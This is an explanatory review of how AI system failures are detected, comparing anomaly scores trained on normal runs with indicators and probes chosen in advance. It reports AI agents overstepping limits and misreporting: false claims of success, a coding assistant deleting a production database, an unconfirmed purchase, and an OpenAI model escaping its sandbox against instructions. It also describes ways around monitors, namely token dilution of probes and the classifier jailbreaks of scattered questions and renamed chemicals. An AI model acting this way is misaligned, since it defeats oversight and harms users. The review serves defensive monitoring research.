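# Detecting unanticipated failures in AI systems: training on normal operation or choosing indicators in advance

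## What the monitor watches and what it learns from

Failure detection means deciding, from the traces an AI system leaves as it works, whether the system did what it was supposed to do. This is hard mainly because designers cannot list in advance every way a system may fail. One approach is to choose warning signs beforehand, such as error counts, and monitor them. Another is to fit a detector to examples of the system working properly and treat any marked departure from them as a possible failure.

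In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use the term "silent failure" for a run that misses its goal without an error or a crash. They describe a four-step example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent (a language model that can operate software tools) serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A customer asks the agent to move a reservation to another flight. The agent looks up the customer's record, reasons about the request, and then transfers the conversation to a human colleague with a courteous message. The transcript reads like good service, but the agent never changes the reservation.

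τ-bench decides whether a run succeeded by looking at the final state of the database. The text alone would not settle the matter, because some of its tasks require no change at all, and there a polite hand-off can be the right ending. The closing message can also be plainly false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the case of an airline agent that announces an updated reservation and a refund of which the database has no record. Among 1,730 failed runs on a later version of the benchmark, Advani classed 36% as false success of this sort and 44% as honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not finish or passes the customer to a person. The remaining runs were ambiguous. By that sorting our airline agent failed honestly, which is no help to a monitor that only counts errors.

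A database check can also miss failures. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on service calls, points out that a snapshot of the final state cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information during the call. Whether an agent failed therefore always depends on the criterion used, and a monitor can only be as good as the criterion its builders judge it by.

An unanticipated failure is a kind of failure that nobody had listed or labelled when the monitor was built. Whether a failure counts as unanticipated therefore depends on the monitor and the date. If the airline's engineers had listed only tool errors and endless loops, the early hand-off is unanticipated until somebody adds a check for hand-offs that leave the booking untouched. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) reports an example from a personal-assistant system in daily use. A logging bug put an error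 page into a cache, and the language model that read the cache turned it into a fluent industry analysis of a platform crisis that had not happened. Every test passed. Wu also audited 15 incidents in this system and found that its declared checks had prevented none of them in advance but blocked 87% from recurring. These percentages are rough because they come from one system, audited by the person who runs it, but the pattern is expected because a check covers the failures its author had in mind.

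### From activations to alarms

An indicator is a quantity, or a named kind of misbehaviour, that designers decide in advance to watch, such as the number of tool errors or the length of the run. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, and nobody picks them for their meaning. Naagarajan and Streif read only the final layer's activations at the last piece of text before the agent acts, because every step has such a decision point whatever the agent does next. Even this subset contains 4,096 numbers per step for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 8,192 for one with 70 billion.

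To turn these into something usable, they compute an anomaly score, a single number for how far a case lies from normal operation. They begin with runs known to have succeeded. For each of the d activations they take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the steps of those runs. For a new step with activations h, they measure how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean and combine the results:

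z = √( (1/d) · Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

A step scores 1 if every activation is exactly one standard deviation from its mean. Dividing by d keeps scores comparable between networks of different sizes. A run's score is the score of its most unusual step.

A monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Naagarajan and Streif set theirs so that 10% of successful runs score above it. This requires no examples of failure, but it means the monitor will flag about one in ten good runs.

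Ten invented scores illustrate how people judge such a monitor. The five runs that went well score 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, and the five that failed score 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9. The threshold is 1.2.

- The hit rate is the share of failures that the monitor flags. Three of the five failures lie above 1.2, so it is 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that the monitor flags. Only the run at 1.5 does, so it is 20%.
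- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. There are four alarms and three are real, so it is 75%, though precision drops when failures are rare even if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay put.

All of these change with the threshold. At 0.75, the monitor would catch every failure but also flag three of the five normal runs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen normal run. Five failures and five normal runs make 25 pairs. The failure at 0.8 scores above two of the normal runs, the one at 1.0 above three, the one at 1.4 above four, and the top two above all five. The failure scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below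 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank normal runs as more suspicious than failures.

### Two choices that are easy to run together

What a monitor watches and what it learns from are separate decisions. A monitor can watch signals its designers chose or the whole activation vector. In either case, the detector may learn from no data, from normal runs only, or from labelled failures.

| What the monitor watches | Learns from nothing | Learns from normal runs only | Learns from labelled failures |
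|---|---|---|---|
| Signals the designer picked | A fixed limit on tool errors | A one-class detector over run length, delays and tool counts | A classifier over the same signals |
| The whole activation vector | No practical example: nobody can set limits by hand on thousands of unnamed numbers | A one-class detector on activations | A supervised probe on activations |

A fixed limit is the simplest of these, because an engineer writes the rule without using data. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests such rules on agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The experimenters planted 50 silent failures by withholding navigation or cross-checking tools. The rules caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on 207 other cases. However, the rules check whether agents use the same tools that the experimenters withheld, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they detect silent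 failures in general.

A one-class detector learns from normal runs alone, an approach also called novelty detection or normal-only training. Its inputs need not be activations. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes each run by 16 hand-chosen features, including the amount of text processed, the delays and the sequence of tool calls. It uses these features to compare XGBoost, which builds decision trees from labelled normal and failed runs, with SVDD (support vector data description), which draws a boundary around the normal ones. XGBoost classified 98% of runs correctly for a stock-market assistant and 95% for a research-writing assistant, compared with 96% and 90% for SVDD. K-means clustering, which works on an unlabelled mixture of good and bad runs, was correct on 85% and 83%.

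With the watched signals held fixed, then, failure labels added between two and five percentage points. The absolute figures need more caution because of how Pathak and colleagues defined an anomaly. They counted a run as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, if an error appeared in the record, or if the run left the path an expert had set. A detector given step and tool counts can infer much of that label directly from its inputs. Chosen signals look much weaker on τ-bench, where the label comes from the database. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored a range of methods on 660 finished customer-service runs, including an off-the-shelf anomaly detector over step and event counts, and found AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.665.

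A probe is a small classifier trained on activations and labelled examples of what it should detect. Probes are appealing partly because they need little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents them as an alternative to monitors that read text, which can add considerable delay and computation. Naagarajan and Streif fitted a probe to 144 failed and 21 successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.793, against 0.842 for the distance from normal operation, and they conclude that the distance does better. However, the 0.842 comes from scoring the successful runs against a reference that already contains them. When they held each successful run out of the reference before scoring it, the AUROC for the distance fell to 0.781. With only 21 successful runs, the gap between 0.781 and 0.793 looks too small to favor either method.

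Training only on normal operation requires no failure labels, but someone still has to label the successful runs, usually based on what happened afterwards. Normal runs also need not be typical. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, only 64 of 660 runs succeeded, and "normal operation" refers to those 64.

Sparse autoencoder features fall between chosen signals and raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent an activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands by reconstructing the original vector from those few. Naagarajan and Streif, for example, train dictionaries of up to 28,672 features and allow 32 to be active at each step. This training needs no labels, but if a designer then inspects the features, decides that one represents giving up, and sets an alarm on it, that feature becomes a chosen indicator.

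### Unusual inputs, unusual states and failed tasks

Any detector that learns from normal runs measures novelty, but its owner wants to detect failure. Considering the input, the network's internal state and the task's outcome separately helps show how much novelty and failure differ.

A perturbation is a change to a system's inputs, sensors, body or surroundings that may or may not cause failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) perturb software agents with tool faults such as timeouts, environment changes such as renamed fields or new date formats, and reworded requests. They divide the agent's accuracy under perturbation by its ordinary accuracy and cap the ratio at 1. A ratio of 1 means that the perturbations did not lower the agent's accuracy, so an alarm on every perturbed run would only be a nuisance.

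Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the distinction precisely for image classifiers. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. It is out of the model's scope if the model gets it wrong, or formally if f(x) ≠ Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. Replacing the network changes the scope but not the distribution. Inputs from entirely new categories are both out-of-distribution and out of scope, since a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly. Other out-of-distribution inputs can be in scope. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened test images, accuracy fell by about 13%, but the classifier still labelled more than 80% of them correctly.

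An input can therefore be unusual even when the network's activations and the agent's actions are normal. Suppose the airline customer writes the travel date in a format the agent has never seen. The network may still produce much the same activations as for any other date, and the agent may still rebook the flight. A detector that responds to such novelty can do worse than random guessing. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes CAPTAIN, which detects computer intrusions. It learns only from harmless logs and scores each new entry by how improbable it is under a language model. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on one part of the test data. That part held a large volume of harmless patterns that appeared nowhere else, and harmless entries could score higher than the attackers' entries.

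A model's internal state can be unusual even when its input is ordinary and it doesn't fail. The 10% of successful runs that lie above Naagarajan and Streif's threshold come from the same airline and retail tasks as the others, and they left the database in the correct state. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a related finding, that some supervised probes for deception detect that a model is operating under instructions to deceive even when its answer is correct. This is a less clear example because the instructions are themselves unusual.

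A task can also fail while the input and internal state both look normal. In one of the airline runs on τ-bench, the agent responded to a standard request by transferring the customer to a human as its first and only action, and the task failed. The activations at that step were close to those of successful runs, as with the failed run at 0.8 in the invented set, so the activation detector raised no alarm. A detector that compared the run's wording with that of successful runs flagged it easily, because hand-off language is distinctive.

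## The case for indicators chosen in advance

A simple rule would have caught the airline agent's early hand-off by flagging for human review any run in which a customer asks for a change and the booking is left untouched. The rule's author does not need to foresee that the agent will give up after one step, because the rule describes what should happen when things go well. A list of such expectations about the result can catch faults that nobody thought of, and it can be much shorter than the list of known faults that people often picture, which is bound to be incomplete.

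*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) presents a general method in which a system has expectations about its own performance. When an expectation is violated, the system notes the violation, assesses the problem and the possible responses, and carries out one of them. The paper describes two machines that lacked such a loop. A robot in a road race ran into a fence it could not see and kept trying to drive forward until its operators had to shut it down. A satellite followed a command to turn towards a distant star, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, so mission control could no longer tell it to turn back. An expectation of forward progress would have revealed the robot's problem even if nobody had anticipated a fence, and an expectation of regular contact with Earth would have revealed the satellite's.

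Their argument for this is partly about what is practical to monitor. The world is too large to model, and nobody knows in advance which changes in it will matter. The system is small by comparison, and its designers know what good performance looks like. Performance measures will register any change in the world that hurts performance, and there is little reason to spend effort on changes that don't.

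### Expectations in a grid world

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns from rewards. The agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and after each move it corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state the agent reaches, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action from there. The learning rate α was 0.5, and the discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but 5% of the time it moves at random to keep exploring.

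The agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. It had 10,000 moves to learn a good policy, and on move 10,001 the experimenters changed the rewards. They tested 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each. The harshest swapped a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10, and the mildest swapped rewards of 19 and 21. Performance is the agent's reward per move divided by the most an ideal agent could earn per move.

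The standard agent had no monitor and kept learning. The others responded after three violations of an expectation. In the simple version, the only violation was a reward that differed from its usual value. The rest also counted a violation when the wait for a reward reached three times its expected length, or when the average reward fell to 85% of its expected level (80% in the last version).

| Agent | Response after three violations | Performance over all moves after the change | Performance over the last 2,000 moves |
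|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Discard everything learned and start over | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive | Discard everything learned and start over | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Move at random 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Start at 80% random moves and return to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | Start over if the violations are serious, otherwise explore more for a while | 0.567 | – |

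The best agent beat the standard one by a modest average of about 7%. The simple loop's advantage grew with the size of the change (correlation 0.79). After very small changes, it did worse than no monitor because it discarded a policy that still worked.

More sensitive detection alone barely helped. The sensitive agent scored only 0.001 above the simple one because it reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor ones, going through three or four policies in some runs. The two exploring agents used the same alarms and earned less overall than the agent without a monitor. They were outperforming it by the end, so a longer experiment might have favored them.

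The sophisticated agent did better by weighting each alarm according to its type. A penalty that had turned into a reward counted 4 points, a shortfall of more than a quarter on a valuable reward counted 3, a long wait counted 2, and a mild surprise counted 1. If three violations added up to more than seven points, the agent started over. With a single anomaly score, it could not have distinguished a long wait from a lost reward. However, this agent also paused for 2,000 moves after each response, which alone would have curbed some of the overreaction, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the weighting.

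All the agents had trouble when a penalty turned into a reward. They had learned to avoid the corner with the penalty, so they rarely went there and nothing violated their expectations. A change can violate an expectation about performance only if it affects something the system experiences.

In these experiments, the designers chose which quantities to watch and how much deviation to tolerate, while the system derived the expected values from its own operation. A later version of the loop left more of these choices to learning. According to Anderson and colleagues, the loop is worth having when D · V > F · I, where D is the number of true detections, V the average value of responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss from responding to one. If a needless restart loses 50 points of reward and a justified one saves 200, the loop is worth having as long as it raises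 fewer than four false alarms for each true detection.

### What naming the failure makes possible

Some failures matter far more than others, and designers usually know which. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Designers can choose to put alarms on those two actions without a theory of unknown failures. One of the twelve reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose measures how bad violations are, weighting them at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. An anomaly score includes no such weighting. Suppose one agent breaks a minor rule in 10% of its tasks and another breaks a grave one in 5%. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.025 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second, so the second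 is twice as risky although it misbehaves half as often.

A named indicator also makes it clear what to do next. Anderson and colleagues had earlier added expectations to a program that took spoken-style requests about trains. When a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, the original program could only report that it was unable to process the request. The improved one identified the unknown word, asked what it meant, and carried out the request after the user explained that it was another name for the Metroliner. If the alarm had indicated only that the sentence was unusual, the program would have had no basis for choosing that question.

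The remaining advantage is that engineers can estimate before deployment how many failures a monitor will miss at a given threshold. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data once in 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 90% of these deletions. One wrongful deletion per 100,000 runs then goes undetected, and the operator can decide whether that is acceptable. Industries with long experience of dangerous machinery set targets for how often failures may occur. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard whose level 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Builders of a detector trained only on normal runs can set its false-alarm rate, but they cannot calculate how many failures it will miss when those failures are unidentified and their frequency is unknown. The estimate for the deletion monitor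 is only as reliable as the 90% figure, and a hit rate measured on test data may not hold in real use.

### Fitting a probe to a named misbehaviour

A designer can easily write rules about rewards and waiting times, but would struggle to write one that identifies requests for help with a cyberattack. A supervised probe lets the designer define this kind of misbehaviour by example instead.

1. The designer collects prompts that show the misbehaviour and prompts that do not, labels them ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 0, and runs them through the model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the designer saves the vector of activations x at a chosen layer.
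2. The probe has a weight vector w, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying the two together gives the token a score, w · x. The probe averages these scores over the n tokens of the prompt and adds an offset b to get z = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ + b.
3. The logistic function turns z into a number between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts w and b to make the total of −[ℓ · ln p + (1 − ℓ) · ln(1 − p)] over all prompts as small as possible. A harmful prompt with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to that total, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.
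4. The designer picks a threshold τ using prompts that the probe did not train on. In use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever p > τ.

An invented example shows the weakness of the averaging step. Let b be −1 and τ be 0.5, and let a harmful prompt of three tokens have scores of 0, 2.5 and 1.5. Their average is 1.33, so z is 0.33 and p is 0.58, and the monitor raises an alarm. If an attacker adds seven harmless tokens that score 0, the average falls to 0.4, z to −0.6 and p to 0.35, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the prompt still contains all the harmful words.

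### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

This is close to what happened when Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short requests and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. The probes read activations from a middle layer of the model. The team then tested them on data that differed from the training data, including harmful requests placed in very long prompts full of code. A linear probe that averages over tokens caught 86% of short attacks and under 1% of long ones.

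Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average avoids the dilution, but a harmless token in a very long prompt may also score high. One probe built this way caught every long attack but raised a false alarm on 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the team selected for further study a probe that computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the plain averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read each prompt and judged whether it was an attack.

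| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hit rate* | | | |
| Short attacks | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Long attacks | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks over several turns | 37% | 74% | 86% |
| Attacks altered by known jailbreaks | 30% | 98% | 91% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 52% | 58% | 79% |
| *False-alarm rate* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
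| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8% | 11% | 20% |

A jailbreak is a way of wording or altering a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. The selected probe handled known jailbreaks well but did badly on attacks that the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro work into stories. It missed 42% of these, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. The probe had no training examples of either kind, so it would have been hard to predict that it would handle one well and the other badly. These results don't show whether a probe for one misbehaviour would detect a different one.

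The threshold reflects an explicit judgment about how much each kind of error matters. The team chose it to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, misses 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. With an earlier weight of 1 for misses, the same design raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it caught 83% of short attacks instead of 91%, and 30% of stories instead of 58%. Reasonable people could prefer either setting, and they can see the trade-off between them.

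A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and the team estimates that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Training directly on long prompts also fixed the long-prompt problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

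Google has put probes informed by this work into publicly used versions of Gemini. But the rates above come from test sets, and the team concedes that its techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system also targets misuse, specifically requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with the faults of the previous generation, which used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a program and asking the model to reassemble it. They got past the answer classifier by having the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, such as "food flavorings", so that the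 answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

The remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the old system by paying red-teamers to attack both and find weaknesses. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. The new system required 50% more computation.

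A probe then reduced the computation needed. For each token t it computes p = σ(W · ψₜ + b), where σ is the logistic function defined earlier and ψₜ joins the activations from every layer of the model. Because the probe runs while the answer is still being generated, it smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens and gives the most suspicious stretches the most weight. This weighting lets the probe treat an innocent opening as innocent even if the exchange later turns harmful.

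The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic adapted from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra computation but need not lead to a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low. Together, the probe and second classifier need about a fortieth of the computation used by the classifier that reads every exchange.

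From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably attacks, so false alarms made up at most one query in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The improvement is much smaller when measured against their own version of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic.

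The hit rate on real traffic is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe when its threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the full system and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is the lowest rate of any system tested, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but a single discovery is weak evidence of an improvement. An intermediate design without the probe had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two. Expert attackers outside the paid program also found a universal jailbreak for the intermediate design, one that works on most of the forbidden questions, though it took them considerable effort and automated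 tools.

The two systems support the case for chosen indicators better than the grid world does, because they work on large models with tolerable overhead. They also show that naming a failure in advance helps with testing. The red-teamers knew what they were trying to extract, so they could find the tricks of scattering a question and renaming chemicals, and the engineers could measure whether the next design was better. But nobody had listed those tricks when the first classifiers went into use, and someone had to discover each one before the monitor improved.

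### OpenAI's monitor for long-running models

Red-teamers can only look for failures that somebody has thought of. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model, trained to work on a task for long periods, whose failures had not been caught by the company's existing evaluations. In one case, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, researchers told the model to post its results only on Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting on GitHub, so the model spent over an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems) and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to reach other models' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

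NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes the company as explaining that earlier models would instead stop at such a barrier and return to the user. People designing evaluations around those models had little reason to test for an hour of persistence. Individual actions were also a poor guide to the model's behaviour, which became clear only over the course of a task.

OpenAI paused access, retrained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a separate monitor before restoring limited use. The monitor evaluates the full sequence of the model's actions and stops a session if the model tries to get around a safety boundary.

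OpenAI says that it created the new evaluations "based on what we observed" and that insights from the incidents led it to add the monitor. The monitor covers more than repeats of those incidents, because "trying to get around a boundary" includes routes that no model has yet taken, just as "no forward progress" includes obstacles other than fences. But OpenAI named this kind of misbehaviour only after seeing it, and a long-running model could fail in some other way, such as quietly falsifying its results, while staying within every boundary. Similarly, in Wu's audit of the personal assistant, checks were much better at stopping a failure from recurring than at catching it the first time. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so testing needs close monitoring alongside it and the ability to intervene or pause.

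In September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Whether or not the July monitor raised that alarm, the incident showed, as the grid-world agents had on a small scale, that noticing a problem is of little use if the response is wrong or never comes.

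## The case for training only on normal operation

OpenAI could name its long-running model's misbehaviour only after it had happened. People who train detectors on normal operation alone expect this to be usual. They argue that no list of failures is complete, and that a collection of recorded failures has the same problem because it contains only the kinds that have already happened. Some failures are also too dangerous to produce on purpose. For example, engineers won't wreck aircraft engines in every possible way to give a classifier examples. Normal runs, however, accumulate every day that the system works, so it makes sense to build the detector from them.

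Recorded failures can be very scarce. *Case Study*, a paper on low oil pressure, uses six months of data from one commercial vehicle. The data contained too few anomalies to compute the ROC curve needed for an AUROC, so the researchers had to compare detectors another way. Similarly, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) argue in *Into the unknown* that, for image classifiers, designers cannot anticipate what a new class of object will look like and so cannot optimise a monitor for it.

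The abundance of normal data is a weaker reason to train only on it when a system seldom works. Most of Naagarajan and Streif's runs failed, so failures were easier for them to collect. But even hundreds of recorded failures may not include a kind that occurs later.

### From virus scanners to learned expectations

In the early 1990s, most antivirus programs searched for patterns from known viruses, so a new virus could get past them. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, proposed describing the healthy computer instead. They took the idea from the immune system, which makes T cells with random receptors and destroys those that react to the body's own proteins, leaving only cells that react to something foreign.

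Their program does much the same with strings of bits. It cuts the file it protects into short strings, generates random strings of the same length, and discards any that match a string in the file. Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. Suppose the file consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The random string 1000 agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, so the program discards it. The random string 1101 matches none of the four, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the new string matches 1101 in the middle two positions, and the program reports a change. The program needs no information about viruses, but the file must be clean when the program makes its detectors.

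If P is the probability that two random strings match, the probability that all N detectors miss a random change is:

P(miss) = (1 − P)^N

For strings of 32 bits and r = 8, P is about 0.05, so 46 detectors should miss about 9% of changes however large the file is. In a test with 128 random strings to protect, they missed 16%. Generating the detectors took a lot of computation, because the program had to try about 35,000 random strings to find 46 that matched nothing in the file. A real virus was easier to detect because it altered more of the file, and ten detectors detected it in all 100 trials.

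This formula applies to random changes, and neither viruses nor an AI system's mistakes are random, so it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody can calculate how many failures a detector trained only on normal operation will miss.

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) applied similar reasoning to neural networks, which industry was slow to adopt, partly because it was difficult to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. An input that differs a lot from the training data is one likely source of errors. Bishop therefore measured each input's novelty and studied how it related to the output's reliability, using a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

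The metacognitive loop, whose designers had at first chosen its expectations themselves, later moved in this direction too. It is easy to write down an expectation about the effect of an action, such as that a package will be at the airport after a truck unloads it there. It is harder to write one for a change that no rule mentions. Cox, Oates and colleagues (2012), in *Noting Anomalies in Streams of Symbolic Predicates Using A-Distance*, dealt with such changes by comparing recent observations with a baseline from normal operation. The A-distance measures how much the two differ:

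A-distance = 2 · max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here P(A) is the share of baseline observations that fall in some range A, Q(A) is the share of recent observations that do, and the maximum is over all ranges considered. If a count lies between 3 and 5 in 20% of baseline observations and 35% of recent ones, that range alone gives a distance of 0.30.

The test world was a simulation in which planes and trucks deliver packages. After each step of a delivery plan, the monitor counted the facts of each type, such as packages inside trucks, and computed a separate A-distance for each count. It raised an alarm if any distance passed a threshold, which the experimenters had to find by trying several values. Paisner, Perlis and Cox, in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, derived the threshold from normal data instead. A growing neural gas is a set of points, called nodes, that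 spread out to cover the data:

1. At each time step, the monitor joins the A-distances for all types of fact into one vector a.
2. If a is far from every node, the monitor creates a new node there. Otherwise it moves the nearest node w a small way towards a, by η · (a − w), where η is a learning rate. It deletes nodes that have had no data nearby for a long time.
3. After a period of normal data, the monitor finds the node farthest from zero, ignoring nodes that it has updated fewer than three times. The distance of that node from zero becomes the threshold.
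4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the node nearest to the current vector lies farther from zero than the threshold.

Paisner and colleagues tested this on 500 normal plans and 100 plans from a planner that could no longer unload planes, and did the same for trucks. They scored the monitors on F1, which combines precision and hit rate. The neural gas did slightly worse than the best fixed threshold, but it needed only normal plans, while finding that threshold required knowing which plans were anomalous.

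The neural gas also gave some indication of what was wrong. In a test with both faults, the truck fault activated one group of nodes and the plane fault another, except when most of the recent data was still normal. The faults could be told apart without being named in advance because each number in the vector belongs to a named type of fact, which is not true of the 4,096 activations in a layer of a language model. The test is better evidence of detecting novelty than of detecting failure. Paisner and colleagues kept only the cases in which the planner still found a plan, so the monitor was detecting a new way of making deliveries.

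### Measuring distance from normal operation

Normal-only detectors differ mainly in how they describe what is normal. Naagarajan and Streif's score is one of the simplest, because it ignores any relation between activations. The Mahalanobis distance takes those relations into account:

D = √( (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here h is the vector of activations, μ is its mean over normal cases, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The method assumes that normal cases form a roughly Gaussian cloud, densest in the middle and shaped like a stretched ball. For a classifier, engineers usually fit one cloud to each class, with the same C for all. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, caution that activations in deep networks may not have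 this shape.

Two activations are enough to show why the relations matter. Let both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula then becomes:

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

At the point (2, 2), both activations are high, and D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.21, so D is about 2.05. At (1, −1), one is moderately high and the other moderately low, and D² is (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20, so D is about 4.47. If the data are Gaussian, about 12% of normal cases lie at least as far out as (2, 2), but only one in 22,000 lies at least as far out as (1, −1).

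Separate limits on the two activations rank these points in the opposite order. Limits of ±1.5 flag (2, 2) and accept (1, −1). Better limits would not solve the problem, because (−2, −2) is as normal as (2, 2), and any ranges wide enough to accept both will also accept (1, −1).

An indicator chosen in advance could also catch the second point if an engineer knew that the two activations move together and set a limit on their difference. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.447, and at (1, −1) it equals 2, which is 4.47 standard deviations from zero and exactly matches the Mahalanobis distance. But the engineer would have to know which relation to watch, and a layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million pairs. A method that estimates C from normal data finds these relations without anyone having to look for them. Doyle (1994) described the same weakness in machinery monitoring,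 where engineers traditionally gave each sensor a fixed range of normal values. Such ranges ignore context, even though the same reading may be harmless in one situation and alarming in another.

Learning the relations takes a lot of data. With 4,096 activations, C has no inverse unless there are at least 4,097 normal examples, and a reliable estimate usually requires many more examples or a simplifying assumption. Naagarajan and Streif's score requires only a mean and a standard deviation for each activation, which helps when few runs have succeeded.

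Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid assuming any particular shape. They store the normal examples and score a new case by its distance to the k-th closest one:

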